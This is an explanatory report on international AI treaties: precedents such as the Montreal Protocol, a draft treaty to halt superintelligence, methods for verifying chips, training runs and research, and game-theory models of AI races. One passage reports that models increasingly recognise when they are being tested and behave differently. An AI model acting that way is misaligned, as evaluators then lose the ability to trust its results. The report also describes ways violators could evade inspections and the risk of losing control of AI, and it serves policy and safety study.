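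The Montreal Protocol gave countries good reasons to join. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and a fund paid for by richer members has spent billions of dollars helping factories in poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Substitutes already existed or soon would, so the cost of compliance was modest.

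By 2010 countries were reporting that they had stopped making CFCs. One of these, CFC-11, still leaks out of old foam and refrigeration equipment, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. NOAA (2021), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, reports that by 2013 it was falling more slowly, so somebody had to be making more CFC-11.

NOAA scientists and their colleagues published this finding in 2018. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then helped researchers trace much of the gas. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The worldwide increase was between 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year. Chinese officials disputed the evidence. The scientists could trace the emissions to Shandong and Hebei provinces,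 but Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) notes that they had too few observatories to locate the sources more precisely. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to their 2008–2012 level, and Science News attributes about 60% of the drop to eastern China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* suggests that the early warning and the subsequent action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Foam and equipment from the years of higher emissions could still contain up to 112,000 tonnes of the gas, most of which will eventually leak.

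The cheats here were apparently businesses, and a government that wanted to stop them could. That is encouraging for rules on AI companies.

### Technologies that states left alone

Cases of restraint are easy to overlook because a weapon that never existed is easy to forget, so people who think nobody can hold back a useful technology tend to remember the arms races. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past planning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The United States also cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft project after years of engineering work.

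Many of these examples are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. Nuclear aircraft were expensive and dangerous to their own crews, and a 10-gigaton bomb had no obvious military purpose, so abandoning them took little restraint. Other cases involve only one or two countries, so they provide little evidence about whether all countries would hold back.

In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain genetic engineering experiments, which combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created something dangerous. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions, and the work resumed under them. The halt had a condition for ending it, and it worked without inspectors. But it lasted only months, the people involved mostly knew each other, and no large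 industry yet had money to lose.

Restraint has been easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned any money, when one institution controlled its development, or when the public disliked the idea. AI already earns a lot of money and has many developers, though public opposition could still grow. The history of restraint shows that states don't always build whatever they can, but it gives much less reason to expect restraint with a technology as profitable as AI.

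### Which features predict compliance

The main treaties and the failed Baruch Plan compare as follows:

| Agreement | Who had to comply | How visible a breach was | What a cheat would gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Mainly two states | Poorly, without inspectors inside the Soviet Union | A decisive weapon | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Perhaps 40 states able to build a bomb | Well at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | Protection from attack | One member left and built a bomb |
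| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state with good laboratories | Very poorly | A weapon of doubtful use | A huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any state with a chemical industry | Well in use, poorly in storage | A limited military advantage | Declared stocks destroyed, some attacks |
| Montreal Protocol | Every state and its chemical companies | Well, after a few years | Cheaper foam | One large breach, then a return to compliance |

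Five cases can't prove much, but the number of parties seems to matter less than what each could gain by cheating. Nearly 200 governments agreed on CFCs, but two failed to agree on the bomb. Countries mostly kept their promises when they had a substitute for what they were giving up, or did not much want it. Whether others could detect cheating also mattered, as the difference between anthrax and CFC-11 suggests. But detection only helped when somebody was willing and able to act on it, and nobody did enough about North Korea's breach.

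AI has some of the features that make a treaty easier to enforce. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear material, and a very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. But a copied model, like a freezer full of anthrax, is easy to hide, and no instrument can detect a training run from another country the way an observatory in South Korea can detect CFC-11. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that another country could check.

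AI seems least suited to a treaty when it comes to how much a country could gain by cheating. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. They also note that AI is mostly in private hands and has far more economic uses than nuclear technology had in the 1940s. In 1946, governments had also seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and they do not yet have such a vivid reason to cooperate on AI.

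A treaty's prospects depend heavily on whether a safe alternative exists. If researchers find a way to build safe AI with a low alignment tax, developers could switch methods under a protocol, as factories switched chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A halt would give them no substitute, which is closer to the situation in 1946. Earlier treaties therefore offer more hope for spreading a safe method than for halting development until one is found.

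Most of these treaties survived violations. The Soviet programme did not end the ban on biological weapons, Syria's attacks did not end the ban on chemical weapons, and the ozone layer is recovering despite the illegal CFC-11. Under a protocol for dangerous AI, the same record might be disastrous if, as the argument about enforcement assumes, a single violation could be fatal.

The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how often countries break such agreements. The IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. If about 40 members could have built a bomb at any time since 1970, which is a guess, that is six breaches in about 2,240 country-years, or about 0.27% per country per year. At that rate, five AI actors would have a 76% chance of going 20 years without a breach. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb,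 and counting only that case lowers the rate to about 0.045% and raises the chance to 96%. If 20 members could have built a bomb instead of 40, both rates would double.

The higher figure applies to AI only if enforcers have time to stop most breaches before they do harm. Iraq was still at least a year and a half from having enough material for a bomb when war interrupted its programme, and scientists took about five years to expose the CFC-11 emissions. Enforcers would have far less time to catch a large AI training run.

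## How an AI treaty would work and what inspectors could check

Inspectors could catch a forbidden training run within weeks only if they already knew where the chips were and what their owners were allowed to do with them. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty meant to make this possible. Its fifteen articles give numbers for most of the limits, but the drafters call these numbers guesses that need further study.

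The treaty would ban superintelligence, defined as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. So the treaty would mainly restrict computation and chips, which inspectors can count. It would also restrict research, which is much harder to observe.

### Limits on training

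| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, with inspectors at the site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training of a finished model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but a company in California would still have to show its training code to Chinese officials. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's behaviour looked worrying. The body could also exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

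The upper limit is about a hundredth of the computation that the largest training runs used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have exceeded it. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes, and better algorithms may reduce that amount. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many are open-weight, so the drafters added the limit on post-training to stop people from making them much more capable.

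### Registering chips

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that foreign inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The drafters assume that each chip performs nearly 10^15 operations a second, about two and a half times the rate in the earlier examples. At that speed, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

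Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. They would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. People with small clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

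Inspectors would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered facility. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

An appendix sets out a plan for authorities to find the largest clusters first. They would start monitoring clusters with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years. The treaty itself sets a 120-day deadline, so many countries would probably breach it unintentionally at first. However, the large clusters hold most of the world's computing power and are the most urgent to control.

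### Restricting research

Because better algorithms would make the cap less effective, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train AI outside monitored sites, and on faster AI chips and ways to make them. Officials would decide which research could continue under monitoring and which would have to stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

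The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The Supreme Court might have ruled on it in 1979, when a magazine wanted to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

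### Who would decide and who would enforce

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The technical body would do the daily work under a director whom the Council appoints. The draft meets some of the needs of an oversight body much better than others:

| Need | What the draft provides | Does it meet the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Every major power | The United States and China lead, and other countries join over time | Only if both sign |
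| No veto for violators | Both Council members must agree to most decisions | No |
| Inspectors and technical staff | A permanent technical body, with inspectors at registered sites | Yes |
| Intelligence | A confidential channel for national agencies, and asylum for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Sanctions agreed in advance | A list of penalties, but no fixed penalty for each breach | Partly |
| Fast action | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Yes, if the Council agrees |
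| Rules that can change | The director can change the limits at once for 30 days | Yes |
| Secure funding | Council members pay | No, since one of two could stop paying |
| Legitimacy | The same limits apply to everyone, but two countries run the Council | Partly |

The veto is the most serious problem. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously. If American intelligence found a hidden data centre in China, China could block the inspection, and the United States could do the same to protect one of its own. Japan used its vote in much the same way in the League of Nations Council in 1931.

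A veto might not protect a violator. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other governments could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach.

A country accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could restrict trade, refuse visas or appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

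If those steps failed, or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It could do this without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise in the treaty not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

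The draft lets any member act alone, which solves the League's problem of delay. But a member could act on bad intelligence or use the treaty as an excuse to attack. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also veto a ruling against itself. The draft forbids using an attack to gain territory or change a government, but countries might not obey that rule during a war.

A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice. During that year, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them abroad, and afterwards other countries could still attack any attempt to build superintelligence. These terms are much tougher than those North Korea faced when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the drafters doubt that even these would stop a determined government. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States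 and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the treaty.

### How the halt would begin and end

The drafters imagine governments reaching the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or banks with AI. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. The full treaty would come only after they had negotiated the limits and tested ways of checking them.

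The treaty would have no expiry date. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success in solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the first system. They leave the exact conditions open, and meeting them could take decades. Both Council members must agree to any amendment, so either could keep the halt going after the other thought it safe to stop.

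They acknowledge several weaknesses. Governments do not currently want such a treaty. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A new kind of AI that needed little computation could escape the limits. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country that openly broke it could start training at once. If all countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

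Another weakness of the draft treaty has grown since August 2025. The drafters thought then that existing models could not clearly speed up AI research very much, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026 suggests this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control how people use existing models, which the drafters say would take more invasive inspections.

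### Milder designs

Other writers would let developers continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Government safety institutes would test each model above a computing threshold during its development and audit the developer's security. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause the project. The institutes would set the threshold themselves. Thresholds in existing proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

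This requires less of governments than a halt, but it needs auditors who can recognise a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing models is immature, and Britain's institute has warned that its tests cannot be used to certify a system as safe. The halt avoids this problem by forbidding all large models, though that would include many harmless ones.

The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 has the same upper limit as the halt and would also require governments to regulate developers from 10^21 FLOP upwards. It would ban human-level AI no matter how little computation went into building it. Governments would hold drills to show that they could stop a training run or shut off access to a dangerous model. But Miotti leaves the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations, so until then governments would mostly report on themselves.

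That agency might look like the IAEA, a model that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported in 2023. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of individual companies. Members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

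Several overlapping bodies might also share the work instead of a single agency, an arrangement that Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick call a "regime complex" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Nuclear weapons are a precedent, since separate agreements created the IAEA, limited the spread of the bomb and reduced the American and Soviet arsenals. The proposal for a halt also envisions different agreements covering different parts of the plan. Separate bodies would be easier to set up, but each would see only part of what a violator was doing unless they shared information.

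### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to solve two problems with hardware. They need to check that the owners of declared chips are telling the truth about them, and they need to find chips that nobody has declared. The main methods are:

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Intrusiveness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Sites and chips that owners admit to | Ready | Low | Anything an owner leaves out |
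| Sales and supply records | Buyers who declare fewer chips than they bought | Mostly ready | Moderate, since it reveals customers | Smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Ready | Low | Small clusters |
| Visits and cameras | How many chips a site contains, and whether any leave | Ready | High | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Location checks in the chip | Roughly where a chip is | Needs better security | Low | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with |

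Declarations come first because they give inspectors something to compare with other evidence. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks. If a factory's records show that a company bought 20,000 chips but the company declared 15,000, inspectors can ask about the other 5,000.

Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Supplying that much power takes large transmission lines, which are visible from space. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. A cluster of 100 chips needs only 70 kilowatts. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips,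 are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Based on the drafters' figures, a cluster of 400 chips could finish a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Inspectors might well miss a cluster of that size. The same cluster would need about eight years for 10^26 FLOP, while 10,000 chips would need about four months. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of finding the data centre in time if a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, but they may not if better algorithms reduce the requirement to 10^24.

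*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Tracking is fairly practical for new chips but harder for old ones. The low end of the drafters' estimate for China is 100,000 smuggled H100s, which could do a 10^26 FLOP run in under two weeks if someone gathered them in one place. A site that large would be hard to hide, but inspectors would have to find it before the run began.

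Inspectors could also locate a chip by having it exchange signals with servers in known places. The time the signals took would show roughly where the chip was. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so current chips would need much better protection before rival governments could rely on this method.

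### Checking what the chips are doing

Companies could still use registered chips to run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. They could do this by accounting for every chip's time. The owner keeps a record of each job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a small data centre that both sides trust. They then add up the time spent on confirmed jobs. If too little time remains for a forbidden run, the owner has shown that none took place.

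Inspectors' accounting of chip time has to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. On the drafters' assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of that total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip-hours to rule out a single run. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, they could leave over a third unexplained. A strict cap gives a larger margin of safety but makes this kind of checking much harder.

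Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the accounts more reliable. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the job the owner declared. Sensors that measure electricity use can show whether the chips were working harder than the owner claims. Engineers could add both to existing data centres, but would first have to solve problems such as detecting a program written to resemble a permitted one. Chips could also keep secure records of their own work, which would give inspectors the most information but might mean replacing insecure chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could currently get around all three.

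A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Engineers could probably set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need to visit the site but not see any code. The method would work less well against training that needs little communication between chips, and it would not stop anyone from using a dangerous model that already exists.

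Secure checks built into the chips will take longer. The halt proposal estimates two to five years of research, and then one or two more to add the new devices to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to be at the data centres in person. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can easily check that a chip is off, so governments could start before the better methods were ready, but they would lose the use of those chips in the meantime.

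The drafters would allow fewer foreign visits to military and intelligence data centres and rely more on automated checks there. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but it weakens inspections at some of the places where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

### Checking claims about a model

Under a milder treaty, a developer might have to show that it tested a model for help with biological weapons, and that the model it released is the one it tested. On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, published a paper on such claims. The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Existing proposals include methods of each kind.

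Auditors could oversee developers by using a model as a customer would, or by examining its weights and retraining it to see what it can be made to do. The second kind of audit can reveal abilities that the developer has missed or hidden, but it exposes the company's most valuable secrets. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore leave the most sensitive tests to government institutes. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but an American institute could not easily do the same with a Chinese military model.

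Proof could replace some of that access. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University explains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a system can keep records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, in a form that shows any later tampering. A developer can then use cryptography to prove to an outsider that, for example, it ran an agreed test, without revealing the model's weights or data. This is much less intrusive than an audit, but it only proves what the developer recorded, so it wouldn't reveal a second model that the developer never mentioned.

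Infrastructure checks are built into the hardware. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area where two parties can run code they have agreed on in advance. A Chinese developer could put its model there and an American institute its test, without either seeing the other's secrets. The hardware could also be used to confirm that the model the developer later released was the one tested. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a rich and determined government.

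Verifying that a developer ran a test doesn't help if the test is bad. Failing to answer hard questions about viruses probably means a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them might still be of little use to a beginner with no laboratory skills. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, so even perfect proof that a developer ran a test is worth little if the model knew about it.

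### Checking research

Researchers leave fewer traces than data centres do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether they are obeying a ban. Some of the most useful are:

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Intrusiveness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Ready | Low | Small and loyal teams |
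| Spying and interviews | Suspicious hiring, chip rentals and inconsistent stories | Ready | Moderate to high | Well-hidden state projects |
| Resident auditors | Forbidden work at known companies | Ready to start | High | Work done elsewhere |
| AI review of code | Forbidden methods in a company's programs | Needs development | Moderate, if it reports only violations | Code that the company withholds |
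| Review of large training runs | New methods that someone developed in secret | Needs development | High | Training on unregistered chips |
| Monitoring how people use models | Users who ask AI to do forbidden research | Companies do it, but can't easily prove it | High | Private copies of a model |

Inspectors would have fairly few people to monitor. The proposed halt would cover about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, by its drafters' count, and only a few hundred of them may be critical. Inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could also pay people to report violations, as the American financial regulator does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects through their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist who thinks a secret project might kill everyone has an even stronger reason to report it, but in some countries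 would risk prison or worse by doing so. The treaty would therefore offer asylum to such scientists and their families.

Most researchers would obey a ban. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth would take 10 to 100 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people who continued might be the most capable researchers or have government support.

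Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers made about half of the technical advances behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them, so a lot of forbidden research could take place on legal hardware. Lowering the limit would not help much, because Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

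Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so researchers eventually have to try them at scale. If they did this in a registered data centre, inspectors reviewing the code might notice an unpublished method. This check is among the more promising because it could expose secret research even if nobody had found the laboratory. A government with a large secret data centre could avoid it, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem.

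Automation makes secret projects harder to detect, because a project that used AI for its research would employ few people who might reveal it. Inspectors could monitor the AIs, which raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but only on chips they know about. Scher recommends preventing the development and spread of models that can do AI research, though that would have been easier before 2026.

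Searches of suspected sites would need a fair approval process. Scher suggests that an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance could issue the warrants. Unlike the Council in the draft treaty, the judge could approve a search over a government's objections.

### Preparing to verify

Much of the verification technology does not exist yet, and some people in the industry want governments to start building it. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that American officials use their existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Neither country is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could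 Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification a suitable subject for joint research.

If verification methods aren't ready in time, negotiators may settle for a treaty that covers only what they can check. They did so in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, notes that they left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections to detect. The nuclear powers then moved their testing underground.

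An AI treaty of that kind might cap large training runs and leave research alone. War on the Rocks calls such runs "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power supplies are visible. Governments could begin checking compliance with methods they already have. But with research unrestricted, the cap would need replacing within a few years.

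## Whether states would join, comply and punish violators

Even perfect inspectors could only report a breach. Governments would still have to want an agreement and be willing to punish whoever broke it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when they would do both.

### Two states, two choices

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build superintelligence or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented numbers that show how much a state values each outcome.

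| | The other state refrains | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 10 | 0 |
| This state builds | 8 or 12 | 3 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 10, to a race, which gives each 3. A state does worst if it refrains while its rival builds. Whether they can achieve mutual restraint depends on how much each expects to gain by building alone.

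If building alone is worth 8, and one state thinks the other will refrain with probability *q*, then refraining is worth 10*q* on average and building is worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Refraining is better only if *q* is above 0.6, meaning the state is more than 60% sure that its rival will refrain. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Two states that trust each other have no reason to cheat, but without that trust both build.

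If a state gets 12 from building alone, it does better by building whatever the other state does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the other state refrains, and 3 instead of 0 if the other state builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states build and get 3, although they could have had 10 if both had refrained. Trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would refrain would still cheat.

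Verification can turn the second game back into the first. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance of catching a lone builder, who then gets 2 instead of 12. The expected payoff from building alone is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8, and a state that is 60% sure of its rival will refrain again. Other chances of detection give these results:

| Chance of catching and punishing a lone builder | Expected payoff from building alone | How sure a state must be of its rival |
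|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 10 | 100% |
| 40% | 8 | 60% |
| 60% | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |

Inspections also raise *q*, since a state that can see its rival complying has less to fear. But the figures in the table hold only if governments punish every violator the inspectors catch. If they punished only half, a 40% chance of detection would deter only as much as a 20% chance does in the table, and a state would comply only if it were certain that its rival would too.

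Belief in the danger also changes the payoffs. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and it values a catastrophe at 0. Building alone is then worth 8 to it instead of 12, and a race is worth 2 instead of 3, so it needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, any risk above one in six makes restraint possible. If the government considers a catastrophe much worse than losing a race, say −50, a risk of a little over 3% is enough.

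Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. If only one does, the other still expects a payoff of 12 from building alone, so it builds. The worried government then gets 0 for holding back or 2 for joining the race, so it joins.

### How much a lone builder would gain

Writers who think a race is inevitable usually model it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both states spend less on safety than would be best for them together. The formula leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both states, which the paper justifies by calling defeat by a rival an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. Many officials may think this way, but leaving out shared catastrophe assumes the conclusion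 that a race is inevitable.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People usually justify racing by saying that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals might attack a project to build it before the project finished. Developers would also have to improve their AI so fast that they would probably lose control of it. Even if they kept control, a few people would end up with enough power to overthrow their own government.

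In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race 1, building alone 2 and refraining alone 0. A state with these payoffs should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is above 11%, so even weak verification would be enough. They also suggest that rational states would hardly need enforcement, because the prospect of a conflict would deter them. If they are right, enforcement is much easier than most people in this debate assume. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the argument depends on building alone being worth so little.

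Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could recognize the danger of superintelligence and still race to build it. Suppose American officials think that building it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as the disaster. Building it looks safer to them, although both countries would prefer that nobody did.

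*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of compliance checks built into chips, estimates how tempting a breach would be. It assumes that winning a race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that a world without an agreement has roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe. If cooperating is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, a defector with a 75% chance of winning can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as it would get by cooperating. A defector would therefore need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favour, which the study describes as very unlikely if chips can reveal a breach quickly.

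The figure of 1.5 suits a state that mostly wants to keep what it has. According to the same study, a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put the prize at 2 to 10 times the value of cooperating. At 5 times, a 22% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating attractive.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad losing control of AI would have to be for states to hold back. In their model, a state that races is more likely to win than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where a small advantage greatly raises the chance of winning, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. At about 8.9 times, each state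 would pause even if the other raced.

A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put the harm above 1.6. It would also have to believe the 15% figure, which comes from surveys of AI researchers, and presidents and generals may be more optimistic. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023, and an American executive order that year requiring developers to share safety test results. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

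The risk has a similar effect when the players can change their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The firms race when the risk is low and slow down to the speed of safety research when it is high, even though they care only about their own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

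For example, suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and that getting ahead of it carries a constant risk. If that risk exceeds 5% a year, both firms do better by keeping to the speed of safety research than by racing forever. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its best models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Companies already keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, and a military project would be more secretive.

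Inspections can reduce this secrecy, but they can also expose military secrets, a risk that the simple game leaves out. Coe and Vaynman, whose research Katzke and Futerman cite, think arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals such secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because governments could keep the data centres that train the largest models separate from those that run military systems, and inspectors would visit only the training centres. They concede that this would get harder if developers learned to train such models on less hardware or across many sites.

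### When only the cautious take part

An agreement that only some states join can benefit the governments that don't worry about AI, because they gain on the worried governments that slow down.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas produce this result when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused. If only the weaker state races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. When losing control is about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the weaker state races and the leader still pauses.

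The leader's pause still makes the world safer in this example, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 15% if both states race to about 6% if only the weaker one does. But it also gives a reckless rival a much better chance of dominating the leader, and many governments would refuse to accept that. Such a protocol is also likely to lose members at the next election.

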